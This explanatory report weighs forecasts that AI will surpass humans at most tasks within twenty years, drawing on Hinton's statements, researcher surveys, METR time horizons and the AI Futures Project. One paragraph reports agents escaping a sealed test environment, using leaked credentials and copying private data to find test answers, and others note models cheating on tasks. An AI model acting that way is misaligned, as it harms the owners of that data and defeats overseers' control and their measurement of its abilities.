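# Will AI surpass human intelligence at most tasks within twenty years?

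## What the forecast says, and what would count as its coming true

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do what people do by thinking, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. For decades its successes were narrow. A program could beat the world chess champion but do nothing else. The systems of the 2020s are far more general, and many researchers now expect machines to outperform people at almost every task within about twenty years. Others think it will take much longer, and some think it will happen far sooner. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what the forecast means.

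Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, is the best-known person to make this forecast. He left Google in 2023, partly to speak freely about the dangers. In March that year he told CBS that he had until recently expected "general purpose AI" in 20 to 50 years, and now thought it might be 20 years or less. On 3 May he predicted "5 to 20 years but without much confidence" on Twitter. Both remarks appear in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong. In an interview that Technology Times carried, he gave the same range and added that he would not rule out a year or two, or a hundred years.

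The performance of models like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in early 2023, had changed his mind. He said GPT-4 had about a trillion connections, compared with a brain's hundred trillion, yet held perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. Digital systems can also pool what they learn. Ten thousand identical copies can each study different data and then average the changes to their connections, whereas a physicist has to teach quantum mechanics slowly.

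Three years later he was still using the twenty-year figure. At a conference in New York in May 2026 he guessed that AI would get "much more intelligent than us". *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in the same talk he said AI would pass the world's best mathematicians within a decade and might match Einstein within about twenty years. On the Big Technology podcast in mid-2026 he said that superintelligence would probably arrive within twenty years unless humanity destroyed itself first, according to Gazzetta's Greek account of the conversation, *Ο «Νονός της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης» προειδοποιεί*.

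On 16 September, after a closed meeting at the US Capitol, Geoffrey Hinton told reporters that forecasts of superintelligence had dropped from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and that many researchers now spoke of a few, according to OKDiario's *Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel de Física y padrino de la IA (78 años)* (2026). In November he told the American interview programme *Firing Line* that he used to think in terms of 10 or 20 years, but that people inside the big companies now feared superintelligence within the next few. 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026) has a Chinese transcript. An agency report of the same interview in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) gives his own range as three to ten years. That month he also said "It might happen within 10 years" and called it terrifying that the safety researcher Paul Christiano was talking about 18 months. Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026)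 has the English wording.

The most famous holder of the twenty-year forecast now expects the event sooner, though it is unclear how much his view has changed. "Might happen within 10 years" and "probably within 20" can both describe the same beliefs. His use of the past tense on *Firing Line* is better evidence of a change, and so is the three-to-ten-year range, though that range was reported second hand. Much of the shortening also rests on the authority of company insiders and Christiano. Still, anyone who quotes him for "five to twenty years" is quoting his position of 2023.

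### What the sentence leaves open

Hinton's dates are about intelligence in general. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes him telling *The Guardian*, "Superintelligence means smarter than people". Other writers keep the word for AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought, a much stricter definition. A forecast about tasks leaves even more undefined.

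"Most" tasks could mean 51% of them, whereas a forecast about "all" tasks would fail if there were a single exception. If the last few percent are hard, AI could reach the first threshold decades before the second. Tasks also have no natural units, so they can be counted by hours worked, wages paid or lines in a list of job duties. A machine could surpass humans at most tasks by one count but not by another.

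Whether the forecast comes true also depends on whether it covers physical work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI researchers that comes up throughout this debate, included the electrical wiring of a new home among its 39 test tasks. AI would have to be able to do this wiring for a forecast about all work to come true, but not for a forecast about cognitive work.

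The date also depends on which humans AI is compared with, as Hinton's remarks on mathematics show. In May he said AI would take up to a decade to surpass the *best* mathematicians. In November, on *Firing Line*, he said it was already smarter than *almost all* of them. The two statements are consistent, but someone who asked only whether AI had "surpassed mathematicians" could be told yes or no.

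A machine that does an accountant's work perfectly at ten times the accountant's salary has surpassed the accountant in ability, but it doesn't threaten anyone's job. Even a cheap, capable machine may go unused because of law, habit, liability or customers who prefer a person. Feasibility (when a machine could do the task) is therefore different from adoption (when people use it for the task), and confusing the two leads to forecasting errors in both directions. Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years was about adoption as well as ability. He now admits it was off by a factor of about three, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*

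### Three definitions side by side

Forecasters who want comparable answers have to settle these points in advance. Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, used two definitions in the survey just mentioned, of 2,778 published AI researchers in autumn 2023. It asked some of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns tasks, and others about full automation of labour (FAOL), which concerns occupations. A third definition, of artificial general intelligence (AGI), comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute, which organises the panel, gives this definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

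| | HLMI | FAOL | AGI (expert panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task", and do it "better and more cheaply than human workers" | A commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", on "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they perform", at "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor" |
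| Physical work | Included | Included | Excluded |
| Whom it must beat | "Human workers", with no level given | The same | The 90th percentile, at 2025 performance |
| Cost limit | Below the human's | Below the human's | Five times the human's, counting the cost of running the model |
| Stage | Feasible | Feasible | On sale |

Both AI Impacts questions exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". For the 39 narrower tasks, the survey defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to.

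The panel's AGI is easier to reach than HLMI in most respects. A system that charges four times a lawyer's fee, botches a tenth of the lawyer's tasks and cannot do manual work could qualify as AGI while falling far short of HLMI. The panel's definition is stricter in two respects, since it sets a high human standard and requires a product on the market. A footnote to the same post words the definition differently, as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Panelists forecast the date when more than half the panel will accept that AGI exists.

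HLMI and FAOL, on the other hand, look like nearly the same event, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Yet the researchers put even odds on HLMI by 2047 and on FAOL only by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain this 69-year gap, which may come from wording alone.

HLMI is the closest match in breadth to the claim that AI will outperform people at almost every task, although it is stricter because it requires every task. The panel's definition of AGI matches the cognitive part of the claim. The prediction that "AI will overtake us in twenty years" is considerably more likely to come true if it refers to AGI than if it refers to HLMI.

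### The machines behind the forecasts

The systems that led Hinton to change his dates are language models, which are programs that predict text. A language model uses a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections whose strengths ("weights") can change. In training, the network receives a stretch of writing and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). A procedure called backpropagation then works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all of them so that the right word would have scored slightly higher. After a vast number of repetitions, over a large share of everything people have put online, the network has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of know-how, because all of these improve its predictions. Engineers write the learning procedure rather than the knowledge,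 and as Hinton explained to *Firing Line*, they have only a partial idea of what the network has learned. He believes the result amounts to understanding, but that is a separate dispute.

A model trained only to predict text can continue it plausibly, but that is some way from solving problems. Developers therefore add a stage of trial and reward called reinforcement learning. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) describes the version that Christiano helped to develop, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind that score well. Labs later applied the same idea to problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem, writing out its working, known as its chain of thought. A program checks each final result, and training makes the working in the successful attempts more likely. Intermediate steps, double-checking and backing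 out of dead ends become more common because they raise the success rate, without anyone having to spell out how to reason.

This stage matters to the forecast because learning from its own scored attempts gives a system an obvious way to surpass people, which imitation alone does not. In Lichtenberg's account, Hinton compares this to AlphaGo, the Go program that first copied expert moves and then far surpassed the experts once it generated its own training games. An obvious weakness of the method is that training strengthens whatever raises the score, including cheating.

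An agent is a language model run in a loop. Software gives the model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes its next action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for days. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems in a sealed environment when the agents found a way onto the internet, set up a message board to coordinate, located 14 leaked credentials for the AI company Hugging Face and copied private data from its servers. OKDiario cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that some 700 agents took part. According to Freedom Bunker, they were looking for the answers to the test. The episode is alarming for safety, and it is also evidence about the tasks agents can do, because nobody had laid out those steps for them and most jobs consist of long chains of steps that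 nobody lays out.

### Reading a probability, and fixing a date

Calling a forecast "realistic" is unclear without a probability, because the word has two reasonable uses. It can mean that an event is likely enough to prepare for. Hinton, explaining to *The Guardian* why he puts figures on the risk of disaster, said that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. By that standard, a one-in-ten chance of machines overtaking people by some date is realistic. The word can also mean that an event is likely enough to expect, which would take better than even odds. Two people can therefore agree on a chance of 30% and still disagree about whether the forecast is realistic.

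A full forecast is a curve showing the chance that the event will have happened by each future year. People usually quote the year when that chance reaches 50%, which means the event is equally likely to happen earlier or later. Readers often mistake this for a prediction that the event will happen in that year. A single outcome can't prove such a forecast right or wrong, but over many forecasts, events given a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten.

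Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to three points from each respondent, then averaged the curves. Half the respondents were given probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years; the other half were given years (usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead) and supplied the probabilities. The forecast of 2047 is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, which is different from a majority vote. The question format greatly affected the answers, since respondents who supplied years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who supplied probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. Both groups came from the same population and were judging the same event, so a difference of a few years between two surveys means very little.

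Conditions hide in headlines as well. The expert panel's median date for AGI is 2050, but that is the date *if* the panel comes to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, to which the median expert gives 80%. The chance by 2050 is then roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40%, where a reader of the headline would have assumed 50%. (The sum is rough because it multiplies two medians, which need not belong to the same person.) The HLMI question has a condition of its own, that science continues without major disruption, and Hinton's podcast remark excepted the case in which humanity destroys itself. The plain chance of the event, with wars, bans and deliberate slowdowns left in, is somewhat lower than the conditional figure in each case.

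The deadline implied by "within twenty years" depends on when the forecast is made. When Hinton said "20 years or less" in March 2023, the deadline was 2043. When he said "probably" within 20 years in mid-2026, it was 2046, so the far end of his forecast had moved three years later during a period of very fast progress. If the deadline keeps moving with the calendar, the forecast can never be proved wrong. Counting twenty years from December 2026 gives a fixed deadline, the end of 2046, that makes the forecasts comparable. Hinton's mid-2026 statement implies a probability above 50% by then. His 2023 range also ends before that date, but he attached no probability to it, and "without much confidence" is hard to convert into one.

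## The view that it will happen well within twenty years

Some forecasters expect machines to surpass people at nearly all cognitive work well before 2046, by the early or mid 2030s, and several now give 2027 or 2028. They include the heads of the biggest AI companies, a small research organisation called the AI Futures Project, and Paul Christiano, the safety researcher whose forecasts alarmed Hinton. Much of their case rests on a measured trend in the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete.

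### The company leaders

By April 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about 2030, according to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. They may not have meant the same thing by AGI. A list of forecasts kept by the GitHub user jdinkla gives 2026–27 for Amodei, who had in mind a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Altman had said OpenAI was already aiming past AGI, at superintelligence.

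Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has since gone further, writing in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI progress becomes too fast to predict. He also admitted that he is helping to cause the events he describes.

All of these people sell the thing they are forecasting, and investors will pay more for a company on the verge of AGI than for one twenty years away from it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) called Anthropic's recent stock-market launch a blockbuster. But company leaders see unreleased models first, and their recent short-range forecasts have been only slightly too optimistic. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. Applying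 that rule to a five-year forecast is a big stretch, but even tripling their five years gives 2040, which is still within twenty years.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project publishes its reasoning in much more detail. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on AI forecasting at OpenAI and resigned in 2024. According to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, he risked losing about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though OpenAI later let him keep them. His colleague Eli Lifland is a superforecaster who ranked first in a forecasting programme at RAND, an American research institute. Another member, Jonas Vollmer, works for a venture firm that invested early in Anthropic, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* disclosed. The group's financial interests give them little reason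 to play down AI, and their reputations depend on a scenario named after a year, AI 2027. Still, Kokotajlo's willingness to lose the shares is decent evidence that he believes what he says.

Their model passes through a series of milestones that ends with superintelligence. At the first, the Automated Coder, a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. At the second, the Superhuman AI Researcher, the company would rather keep only its automated researchers than only the best human ones. The third is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work. This is a stricter standard than the expert panel's AGI, which has to beat only the 90th percentile. Both definitions exclude manual work.

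To date the first milestone, the AI Futures Project used three methods in its August 2026 update. The authors' favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version of the model tracks the excess over 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19:

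log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives spring 2028. The starting value is uncertain. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average uplift of 4, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. But starting at 1.04 only moves the date to 2030. The doubling time matters more, because if the excess took two years to double, Kokotajlo's starting value would give 2035.

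The second method extrapolates the leading company's revenue to the level the forecasters would expect once coding had been automated, and the third uses METR's task lengths. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same people guessed the parameters for all three, and they concede they may have leaned towards their existing views. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

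Once AI does the coding, people mainly contribute "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The model assumes that AI's taste also improves as systems become more capable. Once that taste is good enough, the company no longer needs human researchers, and automated ones build the systems that beat experts in every other field. The forecast for all white-collar work therefore depends heavily on a forecast about one occupation, AI research, and on AI speeding up its own development.

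In November the group moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the automated researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median for it had been about 2030.

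The main cause was a single report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. Their several new extrapolations put the automated researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028, but most of these depend on the same few months of data, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent estimates would. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR needs the company's permission to look at all, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

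Even sympathetic readers thought the group had moved too far. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that people were treating a possibility as the baseline. The forecasts have also moved in both directions. Lifland's median for AI that beats top experts went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026, yet by November he and his colleagues gave it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. A forecast that moves this much in under two years could easily move again, but it would have to move much further to fall after 2046.

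All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, although the authors want it slowed. According to Sözcü, their plan would use international rules to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even if governments carried out the plan in full, superintelligence would still arrive within twenty years.

### Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the US government's AI agency, gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, in a series that Hinton hosts. He said there was a high risk of AI taking control from humans within three years. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, acknowledged that such statements are not based on a quantitative model and that any number is a subjective opinion.

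He gave one anyway in an interview that month, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). If developers do not slow down, he sees "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year. By this he means systems much better than humans at almost everything. To reach better-than-even odds by the end of 2046, he would need to give only a one-in-four chance to all the remaining years together, supposing the first year passes without it:

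1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

He expects more than that. In the second lecture, he said that four more years of progress like that since 2018 could bring billions of systems that outperform the best humans at everything, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He saw no evidence that progress would slow within those four years, and thought another ten years of such progress reasonably likely.

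His argument for a sudden jump starts from mathematics. In October, AI produced a surge of results that in his view surpassed the previous decade's advances. He asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He argued that machine learning is a lot like mathematics, though messier and more limited by computing power, and that companies are putting far more money into automating it. The analogy is suggestive, but a proof can be checked as soon as it is written, whereas an idea for training a better model may need weeks of expensive computing before anyone knows whether it works.

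Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, though he was speaking for himself. His call for the labs to pause runs against the company's commercial interest. He also leads the Alignment Research Center, which works on the problem he is warning about. Few people make these forecasts, and many of them know one another. Mother Jones notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, who has made similar warnings. None of this makes him wrong, but a dozen alarmed experts who read the same report and talk to one another should count for less than a dozen who reached their views independently.

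In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave better than even odds that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil, who is outside this consensus, gave about 20%. But Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, so he also thinks AI is more likely than not to surpass humans at most tasks by 2046.

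### How METR measures the length of a task

METR's time horizon measures AI progress as a number that can be extrapolated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on its tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow worker. If METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate.

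AI agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes through 80%. Neither figure refers to how long the AI works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

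The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height. The points lie close to a straight line, which means the horizons are growing exponentially, and the slope gives the doubling time. It was about seven months from 2019 but has been about four since 2024, as the forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* describes.

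The 50% horizon has risen steeply in recent models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that August, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes by the end of the year (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, already half of the 24 hours that one forecaster had guessed for the end of 2026, according to the post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

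These later figures are rough. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and Rein, one of METR's researchers, called the measurement "extremely noisy", because the suite has too few long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR (2026) had measured human times for just 5 of its 31 long tasks. Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. In June 2026 METR estimated 11 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, but endorsed neither figure.

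METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's summary, some of these capabilities are still growing exponentially.

### Extrapolating to a year of work

In May 2026 METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A person works about 2,000 hours a year. The number of doublings between the two is

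log₂(2,000 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 9.3

These doublings would take 65 months at seven months each, ending in late 2031, or 37 months at four months each, ending in mid-2029. Even if the doubling time slowed to about 26 months, nearly four times the long-run figure, the 80% horizon would reach a work-year by the end of 2046.

This is the strongest form of the argument for short timelines because it assumes so little. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion, or even that the present pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer raise the share of computing they spend on reinforcement learning so quickly, but still gives a median estimate of three years to AGI.

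But a work-year is an arbitrary threshold. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project doubts that any particular horizon corresponds to automating a programmer's job, and reports that Kokotajlo has cut the horizon he requires from three years to one. The choice has a modest effect, because going back to three years would add only 1.6 doublings, or eleven months at the slower rate. The larger question is whether a year-long task of METR's kind resembles a year of somebody's job.

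### Whether the inference holds

METR says its time horizons don't show that AI can do most jobs for that long. Its tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with complete instructions and a result that a program can score. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The human times also come from people new to the project, who are much slower than a colleague who knows the code. An eight-hour horizon therefore covers tasks that would take a new contractor eight hours, and an experienced employee might finish them far sooner. When METR judged agents' work as a whole, instead of by automatic tests, performance dropped substantially.

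Models are also weak at tasks that call for judgment. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. These results matter a great deal to the AI Futures Project's forecast because the job it expects AI to take over in 2027 includes designing tests and choosing research directions.

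Proponents can reasonably reply that other kinds of work may not be far behind software. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, at different starting levels, and a low starting level delays a field surprisingly little. If a field's horizons are a hundred times shorter than software's, it is less than seven doublings behind, or under four years if horizons double every seven months. This reply works only for fields where the trend exists, and METR's evidence for that comes from tasks that could be scored.

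Reliability is a separate problem, because an employee who failed at one task in five would soon lose the job. On tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and varied on the rest. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. The formula can give a rough estimate: a curve that passes through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3.1 hours reaches 99% at about four minutes.

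The most damaging evidence comes from inside the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used data from Google and OpenAI on how agents performed when the companies' own researchers gave them work. Agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's scale were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The table repeats the extrapolation from these shorter task lengths.

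| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Arrival at 4 months per doubling | Arrival at 7 months per doubling | Slowest doubling time that arrives by the end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks at 80% success: 3.1 hours, May 2026 | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 | 26 months |
| METR's tasks at 99% success: about 4 minutes, May 2026 (read off the curve) | 14.8 | Spring 2031 | Around the start of 2035 | 17 months |
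| OpenAI's own research work at 80% success: 16 minutes, October 2026 | 12.9 | Early 2031 | Spring 2034 | 19 months |

So a bad starting point delays the event by a few years and leaves it well inside the window, if the trend is equally fast on real work. Naam argues that the trend is much slower there. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives enough data for a rough check. Between March and October 2026, agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each range puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, in line with METR's trend.

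On the same fit, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling time of nearly 19 months. At that rate, AI would complete year-long tasks with 80% success in late 2046, at the edge of the twenty-year window. That date could easily be off by a decade or more, because it comes from four percentages and a curve extended far below the shortest tasks in the data. Still, METR expects high-reliability horizons to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, and on OpenAI's real work they seem to have grown far more slowly. If that pattern holds, AI will be able to attempt very long projects years before anyone can rely on it to finish them.

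The AI Futures Project can answer that research tolerates failure, because a lab can run an agent five times and keep the best result, as long as good results are easy to tell from bad ones. Automated research would then speed up everything else. But OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs and only 25% of the work of writing the code that serves its models to users. Such uneven gains make it hard to predict when AI research could continue without humans, though they are much weaker evidence that this will take twenty years.

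## The view that twenty years is about an even bet

Large groups of researchers and forecasters expect AI to overtake people later than Kokotajlo or Christiano do. Most of their central estimates fall between the early 2030s and 2050, though the uncertainty is wide, and several of their forecasts put the odds of it happening by the end of 2046 at about even. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

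The case for an even bet is that nobody knows enough to be confident either way. No tested model predicts when machines will surpass people at everything, and well-informed people disagree by decades. Katja Grace, who leads the largest series of surveys, doesn't claim that her respondents are reliable. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* she argues that every AI policy already relies on somebody's guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is deciding. The thousands of people surveyed are also more independent than the small group making the shortest forecasts, but most of them have thought about the question much less. Only about one in ten of Grace's respondents in 2023 called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest.

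### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, with almost identical questions. It writes individually to researchers who have published at leading AI venues, and in 2023 it paid them about $50 each to answer. For the latest round it invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It removed the replies from people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580. The results came out only in September 2026, when Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, reported them.

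In 2016 the researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people) an even chance by 2061. That date had barely changed by 2022 but has changed a lot since, as has the date for full automation of labour (FAOL), which concerns occupations.

| Round | Even chance of HLMI | Years ahead | Even chance of FAOL | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
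| 2022 | About 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

The biggest jump in the HLMI date came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in that interval. AI Impacts also widened its pool from two publication venues to six in 2023, so the two samples differ somewhat. But it drew the December 2024 sample from the same six venues, and the date still moved another five years earlier.

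A forecaster who is using all the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because anyone who expects to move the date earlier next year should move it now. Three revisions in a row towards earlier dates are therefore weak evidence that researchers have been slow to react, and that 2042 may be a little too late. The evidence is weak because three moves in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four.

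Forecasts have also moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that again questioned some of the people who had answered in 2016. Their combined date for an even chance had moved from 2062 to 2076, while researchers contacted for the first time said 2060. The returning group's view was not very firm, since its date moved by 14 years during three years of steady progress.

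### The expert panel, Samotsvety and Metaculus

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes changes in their views easier to see. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, its experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does arrive, they gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a slightly earlier median of 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. It is mildly reassuring that the two groups gave similar answers, because the experts include AI scientists and industry leaders with careers in the field, while the Institute chose the superforecasters for their accuracy.

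The panel's expectations are rising too. In both summer 2025 and spring 2026, 264 of the experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their answer by less than one level. Murphy and colleagues found in the panel's first rounds that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so much of the spread would remain even if the experts agreed.

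Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with a strong record in competitions. In January 2023, before GPT-4 came out, eight of them gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. They defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges question a machine and some people and try to identify the machine. The system had to pass against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could also consult experts. The average of their even-odds dates was 2041, but six of the eight gave dates between 2034 and 2039, and the other two gave 2050 and 2060. Samotsvety (2023) warned that the team's record comes mostly from questions about politics and technology that were settled within a year. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that these forecasters were already more interested in AI than most.

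About 1,800 people have answered *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts. The requirements include passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, according to a copy of the question on Manifold, a prediction market. In late October 2025, the median forecast was June 2033, and the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045. By March 2026, the median had moved earlier, to September 2032, according to a copy of the Metaculus page saved by the Longterm Wiki.

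### Converting the forecasts to 2046

The expert panel's figures can be converted by drawing a straight line between its 25% date (2039) and its 50% date (2050), then allowing for the chance that AGI does not arrive this century:

25% + 25% × (7 ÷ 11) ≈ 41%, and 0.8 × 41% ≈ 33%

The panel's experts therefore give AGI about a one-in-three chance by the end of 2046. Going back one year from the superforecasters' 2047 estimate along the same slope gives about 38%.

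Multiplying medians in this way is only approximate. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 95%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, an 80%, 41% and 10% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2046. Their overall chances of AGI by 2046 are then 76%, 33% and 4%, with a median of 33%. If their answers to the second question were instead 10%, 80% and 41%, the overall chances would be about 10%, 64% and 16%. The median would fall to 16%, although the medians on the two separate questions would be unchanged. People who think AGI is likely probably also expect it sooner, which favours the figure of 33%, but the published medians aren't enough to confirm this.

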